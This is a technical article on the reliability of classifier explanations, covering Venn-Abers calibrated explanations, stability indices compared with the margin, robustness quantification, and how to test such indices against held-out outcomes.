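Suppose the new case falls on a step with 19 calibration cases, 14 of them positive. If the step covers the same calibration cases whichever label the new case is given, p₀ is 14/20 = 0.70 and p₁ is 15/20 = 0.75. The single estimate is 0.75/1.05, or 0.714. With 199 calibration cases on the step, the interval would be 0.005 wide instead of 0.05.

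To explain a prediction, the method of Löfström and colleagues then works through the features one at a time:

1. Calibrate the original case to get its estimate p.
2. Make altered copies of the case. For a categorical feature, try each of the other categories. For a numeric feature, find a nearby threshold and use three typical values from the other side of it, the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the calibration cases there.
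3. Run the model on each copy, calibrate its score, and average the results to get an estimate p′ and an interval from p₀′ to p₁′.
4. Report the feature's weight as p − p′, with an interval from p − p₁′ to p − p₀′.

The weight subtracts the altered prediction from the original one, so it is an average feature effect with its sign reversed. If the original estimate is 0.714 and the altered copies give an interval from 0.50 to 0.60, which yields a single estimate of 0.545, the weight is 0.169, with an interval from 0.114 to 0.214.

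This interval comes entirely from the altered copies, because the method treats the original prediction of 0.714 as exact. Including the original prediction's interval of 0.70 to 0.75 would widen the result to 0.10 to 0.25. That range may be too wide, because errors in the two predictions can partly cancel out.

For numeric features, averaging three copies on one side of a threshold can also hide a boundary between them. If their probabilities are 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2, the average is 0.5. The ICE curve would show where the class changes, but the average and its interval do not.

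### What the interval guarantees

Vovk and Petej proved that one of the two probabilities is perfectly calibrated if the new case and the calibration cases are independent draws from the same population. The new case's unknown class determines which one.

The interval need not contain an individual case's true probability, although two later papers, *Fast Calibrated Explanations* (Löfström, Yapicioglu and colleagues, 2024) and *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026), state that it must. Suppose half of all cases have a true probability of 0.9 and half have one of 0.1, but the model gives every case the same score. With 250 positives among 499 calibration cases, every case receives an interval from 0.500 to 0.502. These values are well calibrated for the whole group, but they are far from every individual's true probability.

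The interval also leaves out most of the uncertainty from retraining. Van der Laan and Alaa (2025), in *Generalized Venn and Venn-Abers Calibration with Applications in Conformal Prediction*, treat the fitted model as fixed, and their guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets. More calibration data generally narrows the interval, even if another training run would have produced a very different model. The original Venn-Abers method by Vovk and Petej retrains the classifier with each of the two possible labels for the test example, so its interval partly reflects how easily the model changes, but calibrated explanations skip this retraining.

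Löfström and colleagues compared explanations with and without retraining on 25 data sets. When they repeated the explanation 30 times with the same model and calibration set, the weights were practically identical. When they resampled the data and retrained the model each time, the variance of the leading feature's weight averaged 0.015 for XGBoost and 0.012 for random forests (standard deviations of about 0.12 and 0.11). In their example of a patient with suspected diabetes, the largest weight was 0.11, for glucose, and a weight of that size could easily change sign after retraining.

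### Intervals for altered inputs

The guarantee no longer applies once someone alters the input. An altered copy is not a random draw from the population, and it has no observed outcome to check its probability against. The calibration step uses only the copy's score, so a copy with a score of 0.6 receives the same interval as a real case with that score, even if its combination of features never occurs. The interval can be narrow because many real cases have similar scores, although none of them resembles the copy.

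Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, tested how well neural networks stay calibrated on altered inputs. They replaced some features with their averages and compared the predictions with the original cases' classes. The original class was still the right answer because they treated the replaced features as hidden. The same comparison would not work for testing predictions of what would happen if a person's income were actually higher.

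Temperature scaling, a common correction, divides a model's raw scores by a constant chosen on unaltered cases. In tests of two types of network on four data sets, it increased the largest calibration error in seven of the eight combinations. Choosing a separate constant for each level of alteration reduced the error in all eight, by 7% to 92%.

Decker and colleagues did not test Venn-Abers calibration, and the errors they found tended to grow with the share of features replaced, so changing one feature at a time may cause smaller errors. Still, their results are a reason to check altered cases separately. An analyst can first exclude altered cases that fall outside the realistic range, then check whether the effect stays similar across retrained models.

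### Mixed labels and sparse data

A predicted probability near 0.5 can mean that the training data contain many similar cases with both outcomes, or that they contain hardly any similar cases. *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Sokol, Thies and Hüllermeier, 2025) applies this distinction to counterfactual explanations. Suppose a refused loan applicant learns that a higher income would lead to approval. If many similar people with that income repaid and many did not, the suggestion is ambiguous. If almost nobody combines that income with the applicant's other features, the suggestion may be unrealistic, and retraining with more data could reverse the prediction.

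More data from the sparse region would help locate the boundary there, but it would not separate mixed labels. Only a new feature could do that, and Sokol and colleagues point out that the model would then need more data to learn from it.

A set of retrained models can help to tell the two apart. The method uses entropy, a measure of how unpredictable an outcome is:

H(p) = −p·log₂(p) − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)

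For two classes, entropy ranges from 0 when the outcome is certain to 1 when both classes are equally likely. The entropy of the models' average prediction is the total uncertainty. The average of the models' separate entropies is the part due to mixed labels, and the difference between the two is the part due to disagreement between models.

| Predictions for one case | Total | Mixed labels | Disagreement |
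|---|---|---|---|
| All models give 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Half give 0.1, half give 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Mean of 0.55, standard deviation of 0.08 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.02 |

The last row is the worked example, in which 27% of models change the class but disagreement makes up only 2% of the total. If the spread shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, 16 times as much data would reduce it from 0.08 to 0.02 and the flip rate from 27% to 0.6%. Nearly all the models would then predict the positive class, but if 0.55 is the true probability, 45% of such cases would still be negative.

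The split can fail if the type of model is too rigid. Sokol and colleagues show a point far from any data that linear models classify with high certainty but more flexible quadratic models do not. Similarly, retrained versions of the worked model would all give a probability close to 1 at x1 = 3, even though there are no training cases nearby.

Counting the nearby training cases, as for one-sided effects, is a more direct check if the analyst also looks at their classes. At TP0, the model's error lies on the sparse side of the boundary and the classes do not overlap, so more points from that side should correct the error, while extra points from the crowded side would do little.

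## Testing whether an index says anything about reliability

In the heart-attack trial from the previous section, 7% of patients died within 30 days. A classifier that gave every patient a 7% risk of death would have a stability index of 1 and a joint uncertainty index of 0 for every feature. It would also be calibrated across the whole trial. With a threshold of 50%, it would predict survival for everyone and be right for 93% of patients, but it would identify none of the patients who died.

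### Stable but wrong, sensitive but right

Real models also have flat regions, some of them where the model had no training data, such as beyond the last cut of a tree. *iStructTab* (2026) describes a model that combines images with tabular data, and reports near-maximal confidence on pure noise and on blank images.

A model's prediction can also stay the same when a change alters the true class. One example is TP4, the point near the surface of the ellipsoid in the data of Ruiz-España and colleagues. Its stability index for F3 is 1.00, so the model's probability does not change anywhere in F3's range. The ellipsoid has radii of 3, 1 and 1. If its centre is at the origin, raising F3 by about 0.2 moves TP4 from just inside the surface to just outside, which changes its true class from negative to positive. This step lies within the stability range, because the search for combined changes raised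 F3 by as much as 0.38. The model predicts the positive class both before and after the step, so it is wrong at TP4, and the perfect score for F3 does not indicate this error.

A prediction can also have a low index when its probability is correct. At (−0.25, 0) in the worked model, the probability is 0.5, and moving x1 by up to 0.5 gives a stability index of only 0.24. If the model is calibrated, half of such cases are positive, so 0.5 is the right probability. The label will be wrong half the time, and only another feature could make it more accurate. The low index is therefore a sign that the label is unreliable, but it would be misleading to take it as a sign that the probability is too.

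### Why the index adds nothing to the margin in a logistic model

In a logistic model, moving a feature by up to w in either direction changes the log-odds by up to a = |b|·w, where b is the feature's coefficient. The highest and lowest probabilities are at the two ends of the range. Subtracting one from the other and writing the result in terms of the case's own probability p gives

stability index = 1 − sinh(a) / (cosh(a) − 1 + 1 / (2p(1 − p)))

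For a fixed feature and range, a is the same for every case, so only p varies on the right-hand side. The table applies the formula to the worked model with the half-width and threshold both set to 0.5.

| Probability | Margin | Stability index for x1 | Stability index for x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| 0.731 | 0.231 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.93 | 0.96 |

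Both indices put the cases in the same order as the margin does, so rejecting the least stable tenth of cases would reject the tenth with the smallest margins. With a threshold of 0.7 the two orders differ, because the index still depends on the distance from 0.5. Even then, the index is a function of p, so it adds no information about the case beyond p.

The stability index does not reflect how far a point lies from the feature means. The points (3, −4) and (0, 0) have the same log-odds, since 1 + 12 − 12 = 1, and therefore the same stability index of 0.32. But with the standard deviation of 0.5 assumed earlier for each feature, (3, −4) lies six standard deviations from the mean in x1 and eight in x2. The exact joint uncertainty index has the same limitation, because the gap at each step also depends only on the log-odds.

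More flexible models can give two cases the same probability but different stability indices, so the index could add information about reliability that the probability lacks. To find out whether it does, an analyst has to test on data whether the model misclassifies less stable cases more often than more stable ones with similar margins.

The margin is hard to beat. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) reviews methods for detecting a classifier's errors and argues that any perturbation-based score must outperform scores from a single run of the model. The usual single-run score is the highest class probability, which ranks cases exactly as the margin does when there are two classes and the threshold is 0.5. According to the review, careful evaluations found that more elaborate scores rarely did better.

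### A test against held-out outcomes

An analyst can test an index as follows:

1. Choose the features, the stability range and the index before looking at any outcomes. If several features are involved, also decide how to combine their indices into one score per case, for example by taking the lowest.
2. Collect cases with known outcomes that played no part in training, calibration or the choice of range.
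3. Compute the margin and the index for each case, and record whether the predicted class was right.
4. Reject the least stable 10% of cases, then 20%, and so on, and compute the accuracy on the remaining cases each time. Do the same for the cases with the smallest margins.
5. Compare the error rates of stable and unstable cases that have similar margins.
6. Repeat the comparison for each important subgroup, and on data from another time or place.

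The first step guards against lucky results. If an analyst tries 20 useless scores that are unrelated to each other and accepts any that passes a test at the 5% level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. Indices for overlapping ranges are related, so the chance is lower, but still well above 5%. *RAT* (2025), which uses sensitivity to perturbation to detect misclassified examples, criticises several earlier methods for needing at least two settings, one of which is the size of the perturbation.

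The next table uses invented numbers to describe 1,000 held-out cases under two assumptions about the index. The model gets 125 of the cases wrong.

| Margin | Stability | Cases | Errors if the index is redundant | Errors if the index adds information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Low | 240 | 72 (30%) | 72 (30%) |
| Small | High | 60 | 18 (30%) | 18 (30%) |
| Large | Low | 60 | 3 (5%) | 18 (30%) |
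| Large | High | 640 | 32 (5%) | 17 (2.7%) |

Suppose first that the index adds no information about errors beyond what the margin provides. Among cases with similar margins, the stable and unstable ones are then wrong equally often. Rejecting the 300 least stable cases still raises the accuracy from 87.5% to 92.9%, but only because unstable cases tend to have small margins. Rejecting the 300 cases with small margins raises it to 95.0%.

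If the index does add information, both ways of rejecting 300 cases give 95.0% accuracy on the rest. An analyst who stopped at step 4 would therefore wrongly drop the index. Step 5 shows that among the cases with large margins, the unstable ones are wrong 30% of the time and the stable ones 2.7%. Rejecting every case that has a small margin or a low index removes 360 cases and raises the accuracy on the rest to 97.3%. Rejecting 360 cases by margin alone would give about 95%, provided that cases with smaller margins within the "large" group are no more error-prone than the others in that group.

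The result depends on only 60 cases, those with a large margin and low stability. Their error rate is 30%, plus or minus about 12 percentage points at 95% confidence. A test set of 100 cases would contain about six of them, too few to support a conclusion. Testing an index that closely follows the margin therefore requires a large test set, because the two seldom disagree.

Overall accuracy can also hide a group for which the method fails. The 95.0% accuracy on the 700 remaining cases could consist of 97.5% for 600 people and 80% for the other 100. When one class is rare, rejecting cases can raise accuracy without making the model any better at finding that class. For example, if the method rejects every patient with a high risk of dying, nearly everyone in the remaining group survives, so accuracy goes up. Counting missed deaths and false alarms separately avoids this problem.

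### Changing the model's distribution

Researchers have long suspected a link between sensitivity and errors. In 2018, Novak and colleagues reported that neural networks whose outputs changed less under small input changes tended to do better on new images. Several recent studies test related ideas, but they measure different kinds of instability.

Detavernier and De Bock (2025), in *Robustness quantification*, leave the case unchanged and alter the model. They work with generative classifiers, which learn how common each combination of class and features is. The researchers replace a share ε of this learned distribution with any other distribution, and look for the smallest ε that can change the predicted class. The worst replacement puts all its weight on the runner-up class with the same features, which leads to

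ε = g / (1 + g)

Here g is the difference between the joint probabilities of the two leading classes, where a class's joint probability is the probability of that class and the case's features occurring together. With two classes and a threshold of 0.5, g equals twice the margin times the probability of the case's features. Unlike the margin, this measure therefore depends on how common those features are. For a case with a class probability of 0.9, ε is 0.074 if its features occur in 10% of the population and 0.0008 if they occur in 0.1%.

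Detavernier and De Bock call this measure global. They also define a local measure for the naive Bayes classifier, which multiplies each class's share by a separate probability for each feature. The local measure replaces a share ε of each of these factors. Suppose the predicted class has a share of 0.6 and a feature probability of 0.5, and the other class has 0.4 and 0.3. The products are 0.30 and 0.12, so the global ε is 0.153. The two products become equal at a local ε of 0.167.

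The researchers tested both measures on artificial data with three classes and four features, which had 72 possible combinations of values. The training sets contained 25, 50 or 100 cases, and the researchers mixed in a random distribution at three strengths to make the training data differ from the test data. For each of the nine settings, they trained 100 classifiers and computed the accuracy on the part of 1,000 test cases that looked most reliable. They compared the two measures with the highest class probability, entropy and three entropy measures computed from ten retrained models.

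With 100 training cases and no shift, the robustness measures were about as good as the others. As the training sets shrank and the shift grew, the uncertainty measures became less accurate, while the robustness measures became considerably less accurate only in the most extreme setting. This experiment properly tests the measures against the classifier's errors, and one of its baselines is equivalent to a margin. It is limited because all the data came from one artificial design with a very simple classifier.

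*Local Robustness Quantification for Naive Bayes Classifiers and Generative Forests* (Detavernier and De Bock, 2026) tests robustness measures on 11 benchmark data sets. Each measure's score is the area under a curve of accuracy against the share of rejected cases. For naive Bayes, the robustness measures scored between 0.877 and 0.884, depending on how the researchers defined the size of a change to the model. Measures based on a single model's class probabilities scored about 0.879, so robustness had no clear advantage.

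For generative forests, a probabilistic version of random forests, the difference was much larger. The table shows the average accuracy on the cases left after rejection.

| Share rejected | By one model's class probabilities | By robustness (total variation) | By disagreement between retrained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 83.8% | 84.0% | 83.7% |
| 25% | 85.3% | 86.5% | 85.7% |
| 75% | 84.2% | 89.8% | 89.9% |
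| 90% | 81.4% | 90.5% | 91.7% |

The forests' most confident tenth of predictions was right only 81.4% of the time, less often than the 90% left after rejecting the least confident tenth. When a model's own probabilities are this poor a guide, another measure could help a lot. Robustness removed most of this problem without retraining, although disagreement between retrained models did slightly better on the last tenth remaining. Detavernier and De Bock decline to name a best measure because the ranking of the measures depended on the model and the share of predictions rejected.

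*Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), a separate comparison, also found that local robustness performed best in most cases, often with a clear lead. The global measure was not competitive in the ordinary setting. The global measure multiplies the margin by how common the case is, so rarity alone does not explain the local measure's advantage.

Combining confidence with distance from the training data can still help in other settings. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, combined the highest class probability of image classifiers with a measure of how far an image's internal features are from those of known examples. The combination matched or improved on the class probability alone in 382 of 385 tests with shifted data. The gains were largest where the class probability worked worst, which fits the results for generative forests.

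None of these findings carries over directly to the stability index, because Detavernier and De Bock change the distribution and keep the case fixed, while the index changes the case and keeps the model fixed. The findings do show that a measure can add information beyond the margin, and that the amount it adds depends on the type of model.

### When one kind of instability predicts another

*How Understanding Forecast Uncertainty Resolves the Explainability Problem in Machine Learning Models* (Breeden, 2025) argues that lenders should check whether a credit risk forecast is usable before explaining it. The paper attributes unstable explanations near decision boundaries to the uncertainty of the forecasts there. It recommends using a simpler model, such as logistic regression, to make the decision when that uncertainty exceeds a chosen level.

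Breeden measures forecast uncertainty as the standard deviation of the model's outputs after small random changes to the input. Breeden calls this "conformal uncertainty", but it does not use outcomes, which conformal prediction normally uses to calibrate its intervals. On four artificial functions, this uncertainty had a correlation of at least 0.996 with a measure of explanatory instability.

That correlation follows almost entirely from the definitions. The measure of explanatory instability is the model's average steepness near the case, and Breeden's own derivation shows that small random changes spread the output in proportion to the steepness. At (0, 0) in the worked model, the steepness in both features combined is 0.983, so random changes with a standard deviation of 0.1 give an output standard deviation of 0.098. The rule for measurement error gave the same figure in the first section.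 With changes of that size, an analyst who compared the two measures across cases would be comparing the steepness with about a tenth of the same value.

Breeden also reports a second pair of measures, the error of a local straight-line fit and the variation in slope between neighbouring points. These two correlated with each other at 0.95 to 0.99 on a logarithmic scale, but at most weakly with the first pair. An applicant would notice whether the same features kept leading the explanations, but this consistency was only loosely related to the spread of the outputs. The correlations were between 0.07 and 0.30 and in the opposite of the expected direction, since the leading features were slightly more consistent where the outputs varied more. "Instability" in this study therefore covers several properties that do not all vary together.

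Breeden used artificial functions instead of loan data because public data, such as US mortgage defaults, have too little nonlinearity to make an interesting test. How often the problem would arise for a real lender therefore remains unknown. The proposed fallback, logistic regression, also needs its own test because it is steepest near its own boundary. It is worth using only if it makes fewer errors than the original model on the cases it takes over. If those applicants really are about equally likely to default or repay, neither model will predict their outcomes well.

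Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026), in *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, use disagreement within a model to decide which predictions are worth explaining. In a random forest, they measure this disagreement as the variance of the trees' predictions. They then add random noise to the input and check whether the ranking of the features stays similar, meaning a Kendall correlation of at least 0.7.

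The table shows the results after the half of the cases with the most disagreement was left out. The middle column is calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Data set | Stable explanations among all cases | Stable explanations among the half kept |
|---|---|---|
| Wine quality | 64% | 73.5% |
| Dry beans | 81% | 99.6% |
| Rice | 88% | 100% |

The filter works well for beans and rice. It works modestly for wine, which the researchers attribute to noise from subjective quality ratings. It did not help on wine for a neural network explained with LIME, where leaving out half of the cases lowered the average rank correlation from 0.747 to 0.725.

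These results show how stable explanations are under input noise, not whether predictions are wrong. The researchers also tested the explanations' accuracy by replacing the highest-ranked features with typical values. Predictions changed more when disagreement was low, but this test also compares explanations with the model, not with outcomes. Even confident predictions can have unstable explanations. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) likewise concludes that a model's predictive performance alone does not primarily determine the quality of its explanations.

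The filter may also give much the same result as filtering by margin. If every tree in a forest gives a probability of either 0 or 1, the variance across the trees is p(1 − p), where p is the forest's prediction, so ranking two-class cases by this variance is the same as ranking them by margin. The trees in this study could be up to 15 levels deep, so many of their predictions were probably close to 0 or 1. A simple comparison with filtering by margin would show how much the variance adds.

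### More stable classifiers and their accuracy

Edelhertz, Nguyen and McCormick (2026), in *Evaluating Ensemble Methods for Algorithmic Stability Under Data Perturbations*, measured how predictions change when the training data change. They used verbal autopsies, in which interviewers ask relatives about a death to work out its cause. They trained classifiers on 6,115 deaths to choose among five groups of causes, and tested them on 1,726 others from Dar es Salaam. They then retrained the classifiers 500 times, each time leaving out a different training case.

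To stabilise the classifiers, they used subbagging, a form of bagging that here averaged 500 models, each trained on a random half of the data. For a neural network, this cut the average change in the predicted probabilities by 94%, from 0.156 to 0.010. The network classified about 16 more deaths correctly, which raised its accuracy from 0.581 to 0.590, with a standard error of 0.012 for each figure.

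The next table covers five of the classifiers. "Labels changed" is the average share of retrained models that predicted a different cause for the same death.

| Classifier | Labels changed, alone | Labels changed, subbagged | Accuracy, alone | Accuracy, subbagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 15.5% | 1.1% | 58.1% | 59.0% |
| Gradient boosting | 15.9% | 0.3% | 54.2% | 56.8% |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.0% | 1.9% | 38.5% | 39.5% |
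| Heavily regularised tree | 0.0% | 0.3% | 41.4% | 49.9% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.1% | 0.5% | 64.5% | 64.6% |

Without subbagging, the least accurate classifier and the most accurate one were both almost perfectly stable. Subbagging raised the heavily regularised tree's accuracy by 8.5 percentage points but made it slightly less stable on average. For its most unstable test case, the share of retrained models that disagreed rose from 0.4% to 79.4%.

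A large fall in instability can leave accuracy almost unchanged because a changed label affects accuracy only if the old or the new label is right, and changes from wrong to right can cancel changes from right to wrong. Errors that every retrained model shares also remain when instability falls.

Stabilising a model can make it much more accurate when instability is the main source of its errors. Edelhertz and colleagues made an artificial data set with few training points near the boundary, and removed 25 of its 204 training cases at a time. Subbagging cut the share of changed labels from 27.5% to 3.3%, and accuracy rose from 77.9% to 97.5%.

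These comparisons are between classifiers. Screening individual predictions requires knowing whether a single classifier is wrong more often on its unstable cases than on its stable ones. Averages over all cases don't show this, so stability could still help identify which of a classifier's predictions are wrong, even though the table shows only a weak relation between stability and accuracy.

### What the published indices have passed

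Ruiz-España and colleagues write that their indices "assess model reliability". They illustrate the indices on six selected cases, five artificial points and one housing district, and explain why each score fits the case's surroundings, but they do not relate the scores to error rates. Their examples would support either conclusion about whether the two are related. TP0 has an index of 0.06 for F2, and its prediction is correct. TP4 has an index of 1.00 for two of its three features, and its prediction is wrong if the ellipsoid's centre is at the origin.

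The artificial data could hardly show whether an index is related to reliability, because each test set has about 120 points and the models separate the classes almost perfectly, leaving few errors to predict. The housing data would be much more suitable, because the test set has about 2,850 districts and the model with grouped features makes enough errors to compare stable and unstable cases.

Such a test should treat each feature separately or give income a step comparable with the others. Otherwise the lowest index for a district would often be the one for income, because income moved across its whole scale, and the score would mostly measure how strongly the model reacts to income.

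### A prompt for review needs less proof

A bank could fairly reply that it only wants to use the index to choose which applications a person should look at again, not to certify predictions. Flagging cases for review is useful if it leads reviewers to enough errors to justify their time, and a false alarm wastes only that time. In the invented table, reviewers would find 75 errors among the 300 least stable cases even when the index is redundant, compared with about 38 in a random selection of 300.

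Choosing cases by margin would find 90 errors in that example and needs no extra runs of the model, so it is the better method. The index can still help once a reviewer has the file, because it shows which feature to check. If a slightly lower income would reverse the decision, the reviewer can ask for a payslip. This works even if the index is unrelated to the model's error rate, as long as there is a realistic chance that the recorded income is wrong and the step matches the size of likely mistakes.

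Skipping review of cases with a high index requires much stronger evidence. In the redundant version of the table, the 700 stable cases contain 50 errors that nobody would review. To claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of stable cases are wrong, the bank would need to check at least 299 randomly chosen stable cases with known outcomes and find no errors. It would have to repeat the test when its applicants or model changed.
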